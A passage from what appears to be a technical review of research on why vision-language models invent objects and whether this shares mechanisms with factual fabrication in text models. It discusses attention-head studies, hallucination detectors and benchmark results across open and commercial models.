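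Tripling each head's deviation from its average corrected 12% to 33% of the conflicts in which the prior had prevailed, less than one would hope if the heads held a suppressed right answer. The method also generalised poorly. On a second set of conflicts, the chosen heads beat random ones in only five of nine models, and 3% to 12% of the answers that had followed the image no longer did after the change.

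Vankadaru and DuTell then repeated the analysis on images that agreed with the prior. In all nine models they compared, the crossover fell in the same band or the next one, and switching off the heads lowered the margin by a comparable amount. They found no mechanism specific to conflicts, so "override" may be too strong a word. The results fit a simpler process in which the image and the prior both contribute to the logits, and the image's contribution is sometimes too small.

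### Does the model have the right evidence?

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, studied this by asking models about the picture in smaller steps. In one item, women on a beach are playing soccer while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach". Text alone favours "volleyball". They selected items in which four open models kept the wrong answer after receiving the picture. The models still confirmed that the picture showed the correct answer, here soccer, in 64% to 93% of these cases, but they rejected the misleading alternative, such as that the women were playing volleyball, in only 16% to 30%.

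This suggests that the models had often recognised the soccer game. But the right answer was always "yes" for the recognition questions and "no" for the misleading ones, so a model that agreed with everything would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second. Agreement bias may not fully explain the results, because the same models rejected the misleading alternative in 53% to 61% of cases where the picture had corrected their answer. Some errors may also be visual, since the picture does show volleyball and the model has to work out who is playing it.

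An image can also override a model's general knowledge when the question asks for that knowledge. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five open models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. The models were right at least 86% of the time when asked what colour "this strawberry" was, but only 18% to 56% of the time when asked what colour a strawberry usually is, because they tended to name the colour in the picture.

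Lietzow and colleagues then studied items on which a model answered both questions correctly. Switching off 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network, changed 68% to 96% of the memory-based answers to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers that already followed the picture. They conclude that these models follow the image by default and need a small set of late heads to answer from memory. The experiment explains how a model answers from memory when asked to, but not whether the same heads are responsible when it answers "parrot" to a question about the picture.

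### Are feed-forward layers the source of the prior?

The feed-forward layers appear to store knowledge, so they are a plausible source of language priors. In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B with 50 questions from the adversarial version of POPE, 40 of which the model had answered correctly and 10 wrongly. They applied the logit lens before and after each component to measure how far it moved the logit of the right answer relative to the wrong one.

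| Component | 40 correct answers | 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All attention layers | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| All feed-forward layers | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward layers 16 to 22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |

A positive value means the component favoured the right answer. Attention favoured the right answer in both groups, while feed-forward layers 16 to 22 favoured the wrong answer when the model was wrong. Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers the visual evidence and that these feed-forward layers bring in language priors that can override it.

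Layers 16 to 22 may instead amplify whichever answer is already ahead. This would explain the figures at least as well, because in both groups these layers pushed towards the answer that the model finally gave. Guo and colleagues did not compare the push with what the layers produce from the text alone, so they have not shown that it comes from a prior. With only ten wrong answers, a few unusual questions could also change the average considerably.

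Their own intervention offers limited support. Weakening feed-forward output in this part of the network raised LLaVA's accuracy on adversarial questions about COCO photographs only from 85.1% to 85.2%. Lietzow and colleagues found that feed-forward layers had a much weaker effect than attention heads on whether a model answered from memory, and suggest that these layers act as amplifiers. Their task was different, but their result also gives little reason to treat feed-forward layers as the main source of override.

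### When the prompt supplies the wrong answer

A false statement in the user's prompt can also make a model ignore the picture. The statement need not match anything the model learned in training. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a counting task to separate this effect from that of stored priors.

The researchers asked three open models of about 7 billion parameters how many objects were in a picture, and kept only the pictures that the model counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe the objects but overstated the number, as in "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. With two to four objects, the models accepted the false number in about 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they accepted it in up to 80% to 90% of cases, and one model described 59 cats in a picture of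 nine.

Nothing in a model's training makes 59 cats a likely number, so a stored prior is a poor explanation. The researchers found that a few attention heads carried the number from the prompt into the answer. Switching off three to ten heads reduced the share of answers with the false number from 43–64% to 1–10% and raised the share of correct counts from 31–46% to 71–78%. Many of the heads were in the first layers, and five of the top ten were the same in two models that share a language model but have different vision encoders.

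Switching off these heads left accuracy on POPE almost unchanged. One model stayed at 89.3%, and the other two improved by one percentage point. Copying from the prompt therefore seems to depend on different components than ordinary errors about absent objects do. A method that stops a model from accepting a false number in the prompt may not stop it from reporting a fork that isn't in the image.

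The word "prior" sometimes refers to text in the prompt rather than to what a model learned in training. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Directions*, use it for a sentence in the prompt that gives an outdated location for a button or menu on a screenshot. Such sentences overturned 4.1% to 33.5% of the correct answers of four open models, while irrelevant text overturned 1.5% to 3.7%. This is evidence that models rely on text in the prompt, but it doesn't bear directly on what they learned in training.

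*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of learned associations and misleading prompts on the same images. Four open models were usually right about objects that were present and about absent objects unrelated to the scene. When asked about an absent object that often appears in such scenes, they were 8 to 38 percentage points less accurate than their average on those first two kinds of question. When the question assumed the absent object was there, as in "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", they were about 36 to 87 points less accurate than that average.

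False assumptions in the prompt therefore misled models more than learned associations did in this test, although the questions also differed in form. A model can answer "no" when asked whether a cap is present, but it has to contradict the user to reject the question about the logo. Visual errors may also explain part of the drop for expected objects. In the baseball example, an object detector also reported a cap at first, but a second check removed it, so something in the picture may have looked like one.

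### Commercial models

Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three commercial models on the same strange scenes in November 2026. They couldn't examine these models' internal states, so they asked each model to complete the statement with one word and checked whether the reply matched the expected answer or what the image showed.

| Model | Image's answer, clean image | Image's answer, strongest blur |
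|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95% | 91% |

The commercial models gave the prior's answer in 5% to 10% of clean conflicts, compared with 18% to 36% for the open models. The commercial models are clearly better at this test, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the scoring differed. The open models had to favour one of the two answers, whereas the commercial models could reply with anything. The researchers dropped the 10% to 12% of commercial replies to clean images that matched neither answer. Counting all of those replies for the prior would lower the share that matched the image to roughly 80% to 85%.

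Blur made all three commercial models follow the image less often, as it did with the open models. The effect of the prior was clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the researchers had to estimate the strength of the prior from the open models, and a commercial model's prior may differ. These tests also can't show whether the commercial models use attention heads in the same way as the open models.

### How much perceptual hallucination does this explain?

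The conflict experiments measure how often a prior prevails when the picture contradicts it, not how many of a model's errors on ordinary pictures arise this way. The researchers chose images that defy expectation, then removed every item on which the model's prior was already right. In most photographs of pirates with a bird on their shoulder, the bird is a parrot, so a prior that favors "parrot" helps the model answer correctly.

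The share of errors caused by override depends on how common conflicts are. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, of which 50 are conflicts, and follows the prior in a quarter of the conflicts, making about 12 errors. If it also gets 5% of the other questions wrong, it makes about 48 more errors, and override accounts for a fifth of the total. With 200 conflicts and the same error rates, override would account for more than half of the errors (50 of 90). None of these studies measures how common conflicts are in normal use.

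The conflicts also differ from standard object hallucination. The pirate picture contains an eagle, which is evidence for a competing answer, whereas a kitchen photograph without a fork contains no object that competes with "fork". The experiments that edited the eagle have no direct equivalent for a missing fork, and they may be better evidence about misidentified objects than about invented ones.

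Results on ordinary photographs support the hypothesis less strongly. Vankadaru and DuTell tested three LLaVA-type models on NaturalBench, which asks the same question about two photographs with different answers. Accuracy was 22 to 37 percentage points lower when the photograph contradicted the answer the model gave without an image. But that answer was mostly a default "yes" or "no" and reflected little knowledge about the objects. Turning the relevant object grey no longer had more effect than turning the rest of the image grey. The text influences answers about ordinary photographs, but much of that influence may be a general bias towards "yes" or "no".

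Priors predict errors about attributes even less well. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) asked three small open models 10,791 questions about colours, materials and states whose right answer was "no". It measured each model's prior by replacing the picture with a plain grey one. A classifier that used only this prior correctly predicted whether an answer would be wrong in 58.5% to 59.0% of cases, compared with 57.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

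Zhang and colleagues also report that a "visual signal" predicts the errors well. But this signal is the model's final preference for "yes" over "no" with the picture present, so it predicts the answer almost by definition. Their evidence against the prior as an explanation is more informative than their evidence for a visual cause. Across individual words, however, a stronger prior was correlated with more false answers about colour (0.42), though not about material (0.03).

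In the masking experiment, Wang and colleagues attributed about a third of LLaVA-1.5-7B's invented objects to expectations. This is the closest thing to a direct estimate, and it is probably too low. Language priors therefore probably contribute to many of the objects that small open models invent, but they probably override clear visual evidence in only a minority of cases.

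## Do the two errors share machinery inside the model?

A vision-language model writes its captions with a language model, so the same kind of layers produces both an invented fork in a caption and an invented birthday in a text answer. Those layers also produce correct answers, so this overlap is weak evidence that the two errors have a common cause.

Three results would be better evidence. The first would be that weakening the same components reduces both errors, and by more than weakening random components from the same layers. The second would be that the same internal signal accompanies invented objects in captions and invented facts in biographies. The third would be that a detector trained only on invented facts also detects invented objects. Only the first would show shared machinery directly. A signal can accompany an error without causing it, and a detector can transfer because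 it has learned something superficial, such as that errors tend to come late in a text.

### Which text error matches prior override?

A question about a supplied document is a better match for the pirate with the eagle than a closed-book birthday question. The picture contains evidence against "parrot", but the birthday question contains no evidence against 3 July for the model to override. In the document case, the document gives one answer, and the model answers from memory with a different one that its stored knowledge favours. The picture and the document both contain the answer, so comparing the two cases changes only the kind of input.

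In experiments, researchers usually use a false document so that it contradicts what the model knows. A model that ignores the document is therefore unfaithful to its input but right, whereas a model that reports a parrot that isn't in the image is unfaithful and wrong. This difference matters little for the mechanism, since in both cases the answer depends on how the model weighs supplied evidence against memory.

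### The same conflict in text and in pictures

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied the text version with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The supplied sentence points to "Google", although the model's stored knowledge points to "Apple". GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, produced the supplied word in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, did so in about 70%.

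The researchers applied the logit lens to each component's output at the last position, to see which of the two words it favoured. Attention mattered more than the feed-forward layers, and the later layers determined the outcome. Two of GPT-2's 144 heads accounted for almost 70% of the total push towards the true answer. These heads attended to the word "Google" in the prompt and lowered its logit, rather than retrieving "Apple". Multiplying the two heads' attention to "Google" by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%.

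Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that in nearly half of GPT-2's prompts, the true answer was not its top choice even without the false sentence. After removing those prompts, they reproduced the main results in both models. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

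The prompt's wording mattered as much as the heads. When the prompt ended with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 5% to 50% with no change to the model. Much of the original effect may therefore come from a tendency to complete repeated sentences. The chosen heads also worked mainly for cars and technology, where a product's name often includes the company, as in "Microsoft Office 2007".

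*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced WHOOPS-AHA, the set of pictures of strange scenes that Vankadaru and DuTell later used. One shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete "The wolf is howling at the". The researchers tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma-3-12B on about 430 scenes each. LLaVA-NeXT still gave the expected answer, such as "moon", in 27% of cases, and Gemma in 18% or 24% (the paper gives both figures).

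The researchers selected the 20 "picture heads" that most favoured the picture's answer and the 20 "memory heads" that most favoured the expected one. Both kinds were concentrated in the final layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the picture heads gave about 60% of their attention to the image and the memory heads just under 30%, compared with 22% for the average head. When the researchers reduced the picture heads' attention to the image and increased the memory heads' attention to the text, expected answers rose to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma. The opposite change lowered expected answers to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT.

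| | False sentence in the prompt | Picture that defies expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small, Pythia-6.9B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Gemma-3-12B |
| Answers from memory, before | 4%, 30% | 27%, 18% or 24% |
| Answers from memory, after the change to the heads | 50%, 50% | 74%, 83% |
| How the heads that favour memory behave | They attend to the supplied word and lower its logit | They attend mainly to text |
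| Feed-forward layers | Weakly favour the supplied word (GPT-2) | Often favour the expected answer (LLaVA-NeXT) |

The results look broadly similar, because in both cases a few late attention heads can change the answer. The models' design makes part of this similarity almost inevitable. Only attention moves information between positions, so an earlier sentence or picture can influence the last position only through attention heads. Late heads are also easier to find because the logit lens is less reliable in early layers.

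The two mechanisms are more alike in outline than in detail. In GPT-2, more attention to the supplied evidence made answers from memory more likely, because the two heads used that attention to suppress the evidence. In the vision-language models, such answers became more likely when attention to the evidence fell. No model appears in both studies, so they could not have shown that the same heads are responsible for both errors.

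Ortu and colleagues checked whether the picture heads matter outside such conflicts. Reducing their attention to the image left POPE accuracy unchanged in both models, though removing the image reduced it to chance. They conclude that the model uses these heads selectively, when the picture conflicts with memory. But Vankadaru and DuTell found that similar heads matter about as much when the two match. The heads may instead help to name what a picture shows, which a yes-or-no question doesn't require. Under either explanation, they are unlikely to be a main cause of the invented objects that POPE measures.

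### Evidence from inside a single model

In their blue-strawberry experiment, Lietzow and colleagues identified late heads that models need to answer from memory. To see whether these heads deal only with colour, they repeated the search on strange scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, where the answer from memory would be "snow". The search recovered 83% to 100% of the original heads, depending on the model. Switching off the heads changed 38% to 59% of the answers from memory and 4% to 14% of the answers from the picture, though this test used only 17 to 33 scenes per model.

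Some of the heads write the answer itself, while others change which information reaches the end of the prompt. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads moved roughly a fifth of their attention from the image to the text when the question called for memory. In PaliGemma, Google's open family, their attention hardly moved, and the information they carried changed instead. Since vision-language models differ in how they handle the conflict between image and memory, a text model may well handle its own version differently again. Lietzow and colleagues also note that earlier work on text models found a fairly balanced competition between memory and documents, whereas their models followed the picture by default.

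These heads produce correct answers from memory when the model is prompted to do so. To connect them with fabrication, researchers would have to switch them off and ask factual questions without a picture. If recall failed there too, the heads would be part of what the model ordinarily uses to recall facts.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) gives the same model one task in two forms, which allows a comparison that the paired studies cannot make. Qwen2-VL, for example, had to count things listed in text and things shown in a picture. For each form, the researchers looked for the smallest set of components that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance. According to Ortu and colleagues, the sets for visual and textual tasks were largely disjoint. This counts against extensive sharing, although the study examined how models do a task rather than how they fail at it.

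Other evidence suggests that a vision-language model inherits some faults from its language model. In the waterlily experiment, two models that have only their language model in common shared half of their main copying heads. Ortu and colleagues also cite work by Yang and others on "hallucination heads" whose attention patterns mirror those of the original language model.

### Is there a familiarity signal for pictures?

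In text models, known-entity features suppress the default refusal when a name is familiar. A visual counterpart would be a feature that activates for a photograph of LeBron James but not for one of a stranger. Strengthening it should make the model invent a name for the stranger. Ferrando and colleagues looked for these features only in text, using Gemma 2. PaliGemma 2's language model is also Gemma 2, so researchers could check whether photographs activate the same features.

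Even if they do, the signal would not explain the invented fork. Forks are familiar to any model, so a feature that tracks familiarity would be active whether or not the photograph shows one. The model lacks evidence for a fork in this photograph. Li and colleagues' probes come closer to a signal for missing evidence, since they usually detected from internal states that a covered object was missing. Captions also have no obvious equivalent of the default refusal, since a model can leave out a doubtful fork without declining anything. A familiarity signal is more likely to matter when a user asks who is pictured, which requires recalling a name.

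### Does the statistical argument extend to pictures?

Kalai and colleagues' inequality,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

allows the prompt to include an image, but the result depends on what the image reveals. A model cannot infer an unseen birthday from other birthdays, so its rate of misjudged statements, err_iiv, stays high however good the model is. It cannot infer from other photographs whether a new kitchen contains a fork either, but here the answer is in the prompt. With a clear picture and a good encoder, err_iiv can approach zero, and the inequality then permits a model that invents nothing.

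An ambiguous picture brings part of the problem back. Suppose an object is so blurred that it could equally be any of k utensils, and the training captions always name one. There are k − 1 wrong names and two valid responses, the right name and "I can't tell". The model gives each name a probability of 1/k, which is below the threshold of 1/(k − 1), so it rejects all of them. As with the birthdays, err_iiv is 1/2 and δ is zero, which gives

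err ≥ 1 − 2/(k − 1).

With 50 candidates, the bound is 96% and the actual error rate is 98%. With four candidates, the bound falls to 33%, although the model is wrong 75% of the time. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the bound cannot rise above zero, and the theorem is uninformative about POPE. Objects in a real kitchen also follow patterns that birthdays do not. If forks usually lie beside plates, the guess "fork" is right more than one time in four.

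The theorem about facts that appear only once applies best to questions about who is pictured. If a fifth of the faces in the training data appear with a name only once, the model will probably lack the names for about a fifth of further faces from the same source.

DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the letters in "DEEPSEEK" is a better parallel for misread pictures. The problem is similar when an image encoder fails to capture a small fork in a picture, because the answer is in the input but not in a form that the language model can use.

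The argument about grading applies to both errors, but unevenly. A model that cannot make out an object scores best on POPE by guessing, but a captioner scored by CHAIR can leave the object out. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) uses the statistical argument to justify detecting hallucination in vision-language models, on the grounds that it cannot be fully eliminated. But Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only in base models, and their argument does not establish even that for clearly visible objects.

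### What do detectors of invented objects pick up?

A detector can reveal a signal common to both errors only if it responds to the error itself. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines seven detectors on captions from six open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Two use only output probabilities, and five use internal signals, such as attention to the image. The baseline scores each object by how far into the caption it first appears.

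Averaged over the six models, this baseline ranked a randomly chosen invented object above a real one 80% of the time, and the best internal detector did so 81% of the time. The difference was larger in some newer models, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, where the baseline scored 74% and the detector 79%.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the detectors themselves relied on position by taking objects from late in a caption and either deleting the sentences before them or replacing those sentences with uninformative text. Only deletion moves the object substantially closer to the start. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained 93% and 98% of the resulting drop in the scores of two attention-based detectors, but only about 20% for a detector that compares the vectors of the image and the word. When the researchers asked for the smallest or least obvious objects first, invented objects appeared earlier and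 the two attention-based detectors performed little better than chance.

The researchers also fed each finished caption back to the model with a blank grey image. If the model still predicted the invented object, they classed the error as language-based. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the internal detectors clearly beat the probability-based ones on language-based errors, but not on other errors. This suggests a signal on the language side, where a text model could have it too. But the two attention-based detectors worked almost as well with the blank image as with the real one, so their apparent signal may again be position. Combining all seven detectors with position worked much better than any one alone, so invented objects probably leave several different traces.

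Position also distorts the evidence that models attend less to the image when they invent an object. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) measured attention in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where Jiang and colleagues had found the difference. Over whole captions, the model did attend more to the image when naming real objects. But at most individual positions in the caption, it attended to the image as much or more when naming invented ones.

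Real objects can receive more attention on average even if invented ones receive slightly more at each point in the caption, because attention to the image falls as the caption grows. Suppose attention is 0.30 for real objects and 0.32 for invented ones early in a caption, and 0.15 and 0.17 late. If 80% of real objects but only 20% of invented ones come early, the averages are 0.27 and 0.20. Repetition has a similar effect, because a first mention draws more attention than later ones and models repeat real objects more often. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention largely disappeared.

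### From text facts to pictures

Detectors of invented facts often transfer poorly even to other text. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes on Qwen 2.5 7B transferred between three sets of general factual questions, including SimpleQA, but often failed to transfer across tasks. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would normally have a similarity close to zero, so 0.5 is a loose threshold for that description.

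*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) applies one type of probe to both text and vision-language models, but retrains it for each. A probe trained on one set of text questions and tested on two others scored 5 to 21 points lower than one trained on the new questions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also describes transfer between text datasets as difficult. It balances its training labels so that a probe cannot succeed just by recognising typical wrong answers.

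A hallucination detector trained on one vision-language model can transfer to another. Shi and colleagues trained a probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B and learned a linear map from other models' internal states to LLaVA's, without using labelled errors from those models. On Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified false words with an F1 of 48%, compared with 19% to 23% for methods that use only word probabilities. The internal states that accompany visual errors therefore seem to share something across models. *VIB-Probe* (2026) also tests transfer within vision, from POPE's questions to free-form text.

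Miyazato and colleagues come closer to mixing the two errors, because they label every wrong answer about a picture as a hallucination, whether the model misread the picture or recalled a fact incorrectly. On one set of questions, their best detectors scored a wrong answer as more likely to be a hallucination than a right one 82% to 87% of the time in three open models. Each detector combines several smaller detectors from different layers or heads, so it could be using one signal for misreading and another for incorrect recall.

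The closest thing to a direct test comes from a competition in which 27 teams marked the false parts of answers about images, in up to four languages (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*). One team, champ, put a probe on Gemma 4 31B and used "MuSHROOM transfer learning". Mu-SHROOM was the 2025 competition in the same series and covered answers to text questions, so the team apparently carried over something learned from text errors. Its system also used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, so even a high score would not show how much the text data contributed.

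Two features of the competition show how such a test could mislead. At least two teams used detectors that read only the answer, not the image, so a detector can rely on wording alone. People also wrote roughly a third of the test answers, inserting errors on purpose. On those answers, a probe measures how a model processes someone else's mistake, which may differ from its internal state when it makes its own.

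Apart from champ's entry, all these transfer tests stay within text or within vision, so they don't show whether a detector of invented facts also works on invented objects.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would present the same conflict as text and as an image to one model that accepts both. The model would see either the picture of the pirate with the eagle or a sentence describing it, then complete the same statement. The expected answer and the right answer would each stay the same across the two versions, so only the form of the evidence would differ. A third set would contain closed-book questions about obscure birthdays, and a fourth would pair ordinary photographs with questions about absent objects.

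Researchers would use activation patching to find the heads that favour "parrot" after the sentence, then weaken them on new sentences and on the other three sets. They should also weaken random heads from the same layers for comparison, and count missed objects so that a general shift towards answering "no" is not mistaken for an improvement. If weakening the chosen heads reduced override in both sentences and pictures but left the birthdays unchanged, the model would have shared machinery for conflicts but no general mechanism for hallucination. If it also reduced invented birthdays without making the model refuse more often, the case for a common cause would be much stronger.

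To test detection, researchers would train a probe only on the birthday answers and apply it unchanged to invented objects. They would match real and invented objects for position, repetition and word probability, and compare the probe with a detector that uses only the text. A result near 50% would count against a shared signal, provided that the same probe worked on new birthdays and a probe trained on objects worked on new photographs. A result well above both 50% and the text-only detector would support a shared signal.

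Researchers can now run this experiment on open models. The head studies above covered models with 117 million to 12 billion parameters. Only the developers of the largest commercial systems could repeat the work on those systems, because it requires access to their internal states.

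## Do models that fabricate facts also misread images?

If invented objects and invented facts had a common cause, models prone to one error should usually be prone to the other. Researchers can check this from a model's answers, without access to its internal states, so the evidence covers large commercial models as well as small open ones.

### Accuracy on images and from memory

*The FACTS Leaderboard* compared 15 commercial models in December 2025 on questions about images and questions answered from memory. Its image test, Multimodal, has about 1,500 questions, ranging from describing a scene to reading a chart. People listed the relevant facts for each question and marked some as essential. An automated judge accepts a response only if it covers the essential facts and makes no claim that contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. The memory test, Parametric, has 2,104 short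 questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The researchers kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer.

Across the 15 models, the correlation between the two accuracy scores is 0.53 (calculated from the published results). Models that recall more facts also tend to do better on images, but one score accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the other. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.82. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the models come from only four companies and those from the same company have much in common. Without Grok 4 Fast, which came last on both tests, the correlation falls to 0.43.

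Differences in general ability could produce a correlation of this size. A larger model trained on more data usually recalls more facts and reads charts better, even if its remaining errors on the two tasks are unrelated. To test for a specific link, researchers would have to compare models of similar general ability and see whether those that fabricate more facts also misread more images, but fifteen models are too few for this comparison.

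The image test also depends partly on memory. One question shows a butterfly and asks for its genus, which is *Racta*. In the published example, the model answered *Thymelicus*. It may have misread the wings, or it may have lacked information about what a *Racta* looks like. Questions like this would make the two scores correlate even if misreading and fabrication were unrelated.

In a third FACTS test, models answer from a supplied document. Image scores correlate slightly less with scores on this test (0.44) than with memory scores (0.53). The difference is too small to interpret with 15 models, but it doesn't support the idea that models have one general level of faithfulness to their input. If they did, image scores should follow document scores more closely than memory scores, because photographs and documents both contain the evidence.

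### Wrong answers instead of low scores

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of hallucination, because it also falls when a model declines a question or leaves out an essential fact. Like AA-Omniscience, the FACTS memory test reports declined answers separately, so the share of wrong answers is roughly the total minus the correct and declined ones. On the image test, the judge counts the responses that contain a contradiction, whether or not they are complete.

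| Model | Images, accurate | Memory, accurate | Images, with a contradiction (derived) | Memory, answered wrongly (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 63.2% | 41.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 76.4% | 42.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.5% | 16.0% | 34.9% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.7% | 46.1% | 64.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 58.6% | 68.0% | 33.6% |
| Average of all 15 | 36.8% | 40.1% | 48.4% | 42.6% |

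GPT-5 mini gave the fewest wrong answers from memory of any model and, by a very small margin, the fewest contradictory responses about images. Judged by accuracy instead, it looks like the clearest example of a model that does well on one test and poorly on the other, since it was above average on images and second to last on memory. But it declined 67.6% of the memory questions, which lowered its accuracy there. Its low number of wrong answers from memory came mostly from this caution, because only half of the answers it did give were right.

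The change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is a better example of factual and visual errors changing separately, because it holds by either measure. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the newer model made 35% fewer errors on the memory test. On images, its accuracy was almost unchanged and its rate of contradictions rose slightly. A developer can therefore reduce factual errors substantially without reducing visual ones. The two kinds of error could still share a cause. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro could have stored more facts but kept the same tendency to answer when it lacked evidence.

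Across all 15 models, the correlation between the rate of wrong answers from memory and the rate of image responses that contradict the references is 0.45, but the confidence interval includes zero. Removing Grok 4 Fast lowers the correlation to 0.20. Grok 4 gave fewer wrong answers from memory than average but contradicted the references in 68% of its image responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with wrong answers to 64% of the memory questions and slightly better than average results on images.

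The image error rate has its own faults. A longer response gives the judge more claims to reject. One model's description of a mural of the letters A to I covered every essential fact but failed because it called the artist's black signature white. The judge is also unreliable, as people agreed with only 63% of the contradictions it reported. Such noise makes any real correlation look weaker and limits how high a good model can score.

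This may help to explain why the best image score had not risen by the spring. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), the best memory score had reached 78.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) by 25 March, but the best image score among 21 models was still 46.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). All these models are older than the flagships of late 2026, which may have a different balance of errors.

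### Perception without pictures

In a simulated world, software can determine what is true, so no fallible judge is needed. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) used three such worlds and counted any claim that was false in the relevant world as a hallucination. The first is a set of small grid-based rooms with objects, doors, fires and floods. The second consists of chess positions, and the third consists of logs from software tasks on a Linux computer.

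The questions fall into several types. Perceptual questions ask about something in the current observation, such as whether a room has a key. Memory questions ask about earlier observations or a long series of changes. Causal questions mostly ask the model to predict the result of an action, such as which tiles will be passable after a flood spreads, but in the logs they ask what caused an outcome. Uncertainty questions can't be answered from the available evidence, so the model should say it can't tell.

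The following error rates are for two models that reasoned before answering.

| World and model | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid rooms, GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| Grid rooms, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 3.8% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Chess, GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | not tested |
| Chess, Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.7% | 2.1% | 48.0% | not tested |
| Software logs, GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 23.1% |
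| Software logs, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 39.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that frontier models have nearly solved reading information they observe directly, but still struggle to simulate what happens next. The results from the grid rooms support both claims. In chess and the software logs, however, GPT-5.5 made few causal errors, so the difficulty of prediction depends on the world as well as the model. Claude's 22.7% on perceptual chess questions is only partly an exception to the first claim, because those questions asked whether a piece was defended or open to capture, which requires applying the rules as well as reading the board.

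The models tended to get different kinds of questions wrong. In the grid rooms, Kimi K2.6 got 5.4% of perceptual questions and 47.4% of causal questions wrong. GLM-5 got 19.8% of perceptual questions wrong but made no errors on uncertainty questions. In the logs, however, GLM-5 got 33.7% of uncertainty questions wrong, so a model that correctly expresses uncertainty in one setting may not do so in another.

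All the "perceptual" questions in HalluWorld are text. The model receives a list of objects, a grid or chessboard drawn with keyboard characters, or a log. No vision encoder is involved, so an error means the model misread the text it was given. The memory questions concern events in the prompt, not facts the model learned in training. HalluWorld therefore can't show whether a model that misreads photographs also invents facts, although it separates several other kinds of error.

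Its comparison of two text formats is still relevant to images. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 18.8% of questions when the grid world came as a list of objects and on 39.5% when it came as a drawing in characters. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 1.1% to 3.1%. Working out a spatial layout can therefore cause errors even when the model is given every character, and some errors with photographs may have the same cause.

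Real pictures remain much harder. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers edited an essential part of an object out of each of 452 images and asked nine recent models whether that part was visible. The models answered correctly for only 40% to 70% of the edited images, compared with 94% to 99.8% of the originals. GPT-6.1 Sol was right on 46.9% of the edited images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 54.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 70.1%. When the models were wrong, they more often called the missing part clearly visible than hard to see. All nine were wrong on 73 of the edited images, even though most human annotators agreed that the part was missing from them.

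The edits make the pictures contradict what a viewer would expect, so the error rate on ordinary photographs should be far lower. But near-perfect accuracy in reading a list of objects does not carry over to images where something expected is missing.

### Recalling facts about what a picture shows

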